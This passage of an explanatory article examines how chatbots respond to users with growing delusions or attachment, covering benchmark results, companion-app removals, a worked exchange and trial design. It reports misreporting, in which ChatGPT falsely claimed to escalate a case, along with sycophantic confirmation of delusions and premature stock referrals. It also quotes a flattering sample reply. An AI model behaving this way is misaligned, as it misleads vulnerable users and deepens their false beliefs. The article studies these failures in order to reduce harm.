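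Extending it to delusions would be harder, because a user can remove the contact at any time, and someone who believes their contact is part of a plot probably would. A user could agree in advance to a week's delay before a removal takes effect, much as some psychiatric patients write down while well what they want to happen if they fall ill. The alerts would also have to actually be sent. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) found that when Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT to report his case to OpenAI, it told him it was escalating the conversation for internal review, although it had no way to do so.

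Ending the conversation stops both the contact and the bond, at least for that evening. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day, from a fictional man who is stressed, isolated and short of sleep and gradually becomes psychotic. Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation once, after the last message, when he was most unwell. Anthropic had introduced that ability to protect the model's welfare, not the user's. There is no evidence that ending a conversation helps someone in this state, and it removes the only participant with a record of how ill they have become. A chatbot should do it only as a last resort, after directing the person to other help.

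### Stock advice and sudden changes of tone

Chatbots can advise someone to see a therapist too early, or so casually that the advice means nothing. In Sterna and colleagues' test, Claude Haiku 4.5 began treating the man as a psychiatric case on day 3, when his experiences were still mild, and told him to step away from the chatbot and get professional help. It gave this kind of advice on 28 of the 30 days. Claude Opus 3 and DeepSeek-V3 each mentioned professional help only once, on day 3, although he later got worse. GPT-5.1 Instant had settled on a clinical view of his condition by day 21 and offered plenty of comfort, but it never suggested that he take a break from talking to it.

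The man in the script couldn't act on any of this advice because the researchers had fixed his messages in advance. A real user might have seen a doctor on day 4, or left in annoyance. Sophie Rottenberg already had a therapist, so a stock referral to therapy would have told her nothing new. It might have been more useful to ask her whether the therapist knew.

Users may feel betrayed when a chatbot that has encouraged a belief for weeks abruptly calls it a symptom. Claude Opus 4.1 made this switch almost overnight, on day 21. Nicholls and colleagues think the best replies explained the change. Claude Opus 4.5 typically stopped the discussion, said it was not the conscious being it had appeared to be, admitted it had helped build the delusion, and urged Lee to contact someone while making clear that it wasn't abandoning him. GPT-5.2 Instant sometimes apologised too, but at other times it described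 the earlier conversation as metaphor, which a user who had meant it literally could experience as gaslighting.

Gemini 3 Pro often avoided the break by arguing from inside the delusion. For example, it urged Lee to keep taking his mood stabilisers because they protected his ability to catalogue glitches in the simulation. That may keep someone on their medication for a week, but it confirms the belief, and the advice fails as soon as the user decides the chatbot has misunderstood the rules of the simulation. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same mistake in a few replies. It is a reasonable guess that an honest apology would work better on a real person, but nobody has tested it.

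### When a companion changes or disappears

In February 2023, after an order from Italy's data protection authority, the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play for all its users without warning. Chatbots that had returned their users' advances now replied "let's change the subject". Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the change. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points but barely changed over the same weeks of 2022, so the season doesn't explain the reaction.

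De Freitas and colleagues also asked 101 Replika users about their relationships. On average, they felt closer to the chatbot than to a close friend, though not as close as to a family member. In another survey, 120 users imagined losing various things for good, and expected to mourn Replika (64 on a 100-point scale) more than a favourite brand (47) but less than a pet (75). The researchers recruited both groups through Replika's online communities, so the results describe devoted users, but these are the users a company would have in mind if it withdrew a chatbot to protect people from dependence.

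OpenAI met a similar reaction in August 2025, when it made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. One student told the company's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 protest posts from 381 accounts. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Many writers objected mainly to having no choice. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option within days. When it retired the model in early 2026, users protested again and, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), called its successors "cold" and "soulless".

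*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that the Replika change produced more sadness and more signs of poor mental health than the switch to GPT-5. After both changes, people who had described the chatbot as an attachment figure were the most likely to express distress.

This grief is also unusually lonely. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) notes that the loss is sudden and total, and that other people seldom recognise it as a real bereavement. A user with few outside ties may have nobody to tell. Nicholls and colleagues also warn that a user who loses the chatbot may keep the false beliefs it helped to build.

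Companies could at least give notice and let people choose when to switch. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026) bases its designs for gentler endings on a theory of bereavement in which people alternate between facing the loss and getting on with their lives. A farewell might help people face the loss, but too much commemoration could prolong the dependence.

Users who lose a companion can also look for it elsewhere. Lai cites research on the closure of Soulmate, another companion app, in which some users tried to "reincarnate" their companion on a different service. Moving could be dangerous because products differ so much. In *DelusionEval*, 15.6% of GPT-5.4's replies showed delusional behaviour, compared with about 70% for xAI's Grok 4.20. If a restriction halved GPT-5.4's rate but drove more than one in eight of its users to Grok, the group as a whole would receive more delusional replies than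 before.

### A worked exchange

A woman who divorced in the spring has moved to a city where she knows nobody. For two weeks she has spent her evenings with a chatbot, developing a theory that the gaps between prime numbers predict earthquakes. The chatbot has called it a breakthrough several times. Now she writes that the chatbot understands the theory and nobody else would.

A poor reply would be: "I do understand, and what we have found together is extraordinary. Most people aren't ready for ideas like this. Shall we work out what it means for next year?" This accepts the theory as true and presents the chatbot as a fellow discoverer. It also treats her isolation as evidence that she is right, so a friend's scepticism would only strengthen her belief. The closing question encourages her to continue the conversation.

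A better reply might run as follows.

| What the chatbot writes | Reason |
|---|---|
| "Starting again in a city where you know nobody sounds hard, and I can see why this has been good company." | It acknowledges how she feels without endorsing the theory. Her move affects the tone and nothing else. |
| "I have to correct something, though. I called this a breakthrough, and I had no evidence for that. The mistake was mine." | It explains the change of tone, so she has less reason to feel tricked or blamed. |
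| "You could test it. List ten days next month when the theory predicts an earthquake above magnitude 6, and ten when it rules one out. Then ask someone else to check both lists." | Outside checking is what ended Brooks's belief. Fixed lists and another checker make a miss harder to explain away. |
| "Has anyone else seen it?" | It finds out whether anybody is in a position to object. |
| "You said your sister teaches physics. Would she tell you if she thought it was wrong?" | A named person is easier to ring than "people you trust". Brooks's friends saw his theory and cheered him on, so it matters whether she would object. |

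The reply doesn't mention a therapist. So far the woman is lonely and probably wrong about earthquakes, and treating that as an illness could end the conversation before she answers the question about her sister. The reply also doesn't say that the chatbot is only a machine, because she already knows this and hearing it would be unkind when she has just said she has no one else.

Her next message could change what she needs. If she says she hasn't slept for three nights, the chatbot should stop discussing earthquakes, say plainly that going without sleep can make ideas feel more certain than they are, and encourage her to see a doctor that day. If she says that her sister is a seismologist who read the theory and found it interesting, the chatbot can go back to helping with the test.

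The test itself carries some risk. When Lee asked for ways to test the simulation, GPT-5.2 Instant initially suggested some. Nicholls and colleagues objected that a person committed to a delusion may incorporate any result into the delusion. The earthquake test is safer because it has a public answer and someone else reads it, but a chatbot should not offer experiments to a user who already sees hidden signals everywhere.

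### How researchers test replies

Most tests give a model a troubled user's messages and score what it writes back. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) used simulated conversations in which a delusion grows in stages until the user treats the chatbot as their sole confidant. *Lost in Delusion* (June 2026) reused that paper's three scores, which cover confirming a delusion, enabling harm and directing the user to help. It ran 4,200 conversations of 16 turns each, matching those with a deluded user to control conversations in which the same fictional person was equally distressed but had no delusion.

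GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of turns. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models did so in 53% to 61%. When asked, the open models usually identified the user's distress, but some failed to act on it. In the most dangerous phase, the open model OLMo-3-7B directed distressed users toward help in 37.2% of turns without a delusion but only 8.3% of turns with one.

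Telling these weaker models to assess the user's distress before replying made them enable less harm in the ordinary conversations, but not in the delusional ones. Telling them to check for delusional beliefs, and giving them guidance on how to respond, did make them confirm delusions less. *AI Psychosis* (2026) similarly found that users' delusional language escalated substantially less when replies were adjusted to a running score of that language. Both methods depend on recognising the delusion, but OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of delusional turns, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of non-delusional ones.

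*DelusionEval*, from August 2026, uses 589 real conversation histories instead of fictional users. After each user message, the tested model is given the real conversation so far and writes the next reply. Another model, GPT-5.1, scores that reply for 16 kinds of behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic interest. The researchers then discard the reply and continue with the original conversation, so every model gets the same messages.

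| Model | Delusional replies | Replies building a relationship | Replies facilitating harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 86.2% | 67.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 70.0% | 53.4% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% | Under 1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.2% | 7.1% | 0% |

Comparing newer models with the top row exaggerates their improvement. Moore and colleagues chose these conversations because the original replies were harmful, so even GPT-4o, which had written most of those replies, did much better when it answered again. GPT-5.4 is more fairly compared with the second row, and it still does much better. But newer and larger models weren't always safer. Claude Opus 4.7 built a relationship in 27.0% of its replies, about twice the rate of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. One small model, Qwen3.5-9B, rarely encouraged delusions but discouraged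 harm in only 5.0% of the replies where it should have, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

The tests also use different standards for a good reply. *Lost in Delusion* counts directing someone to help as a success whenever it happens, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored close to the top. Sterna and colleagues counted the same model's early referrals as a failure. *Lost in Delusion* also found that Haiku dismissed users' feelings more than GPT-5.5 did, which fits that criticism. A developer who trained a model on the safety scores alone could end up with one that refers everybody to a doctor.

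Nearly all these tests use the developer interface (API) rather than the products people chat with. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the two directly, in 56 conversations of 20 turns. A product may add hidden instructions and memories of earlier chats, and Moore and colleagues think such differences may partly explain why GPT-4o behaved better in their test than it had with real users. They caution that a good score doesn't show a model is clinically safe. All of these benchmarks score replies rather than effects on users, and a user may still lose sleep after a reply that two psychologists rated highly.

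### A trial that counts people

To find out whether a change reduces harm, a company would have to assign it to users at random and see what happens to them. Suppose that it made its chatbot less willing to accept false premises, and hoped to reduce the share of users with heightened attachment from 0.15% to 0.10%. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

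where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The answer is about 78,000 people per group, of whom about 117 would be affected in one group and 78 in the other. By comparison, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* had 183 participants in all. Only a company or its partners could run the larger trial, but 156,000 people are less than 0.02% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

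Testing a response to something a user has said takes far fewer people, because the company can wait to randomise users until they say it. The rates in the last two rows below are assumptions.

| Who takes part | Fall to detect | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| All users, signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% to 0.047% | 168,000 |
| All users, heightened attachment | 0.15% to 0.10% | 78,000 |
| Users who already show moderate attachment | 1.5% to 1.0% | 7,700 |
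| Users who have just claimed a mission for the second time, and still believe in it three months later | 30% to 20% | 290 |

The last trial could compare the chatbot's usual reply with one that also asks who else knows and suggests a particular person to contact. Both groups would get the normal help in a crisis, and an independent board could stop the trial if either group did badly. The trial would test the outside-ties condition more directly than anything in the conversion research, because it would randomize whose friends got a chance to object. The researchers would need to ask users whether they contacted anyone and what that person said. Otherwise, if the added prompt didn't help, they couldn't tell whether objections don't work or nobody objected.

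They shouldn't rely on the chat to measure the outcome. A user who learns that certain statements lead to questions about their sister may stop making those statements without getting any better. Detection errors would also make the trial of all users much larger. If software caught 80% of attached users and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others, it would take about 196,000 people per group to detect the same fall from 0.15% to 0.10%. Short surveys could instead cover sleep, work, money and time with other people, with clinical interviews for a random sample.

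Getting consent is difficult because people who know that researchers are reading their messages may write differently. To deal with this, researchers in the Replika trial asked for the chat logs only at the end, when participants could still refuse. A company could tell people at the start that it was comparing versions of the chatbot, survey them every week, and ask for their conversations later.

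Above all, the researchers would have to keep in touch with people who stop using the product. The company's records look the same whether a user left because a friend talked them out of the belief or because they switched to a more flattering chatbot.
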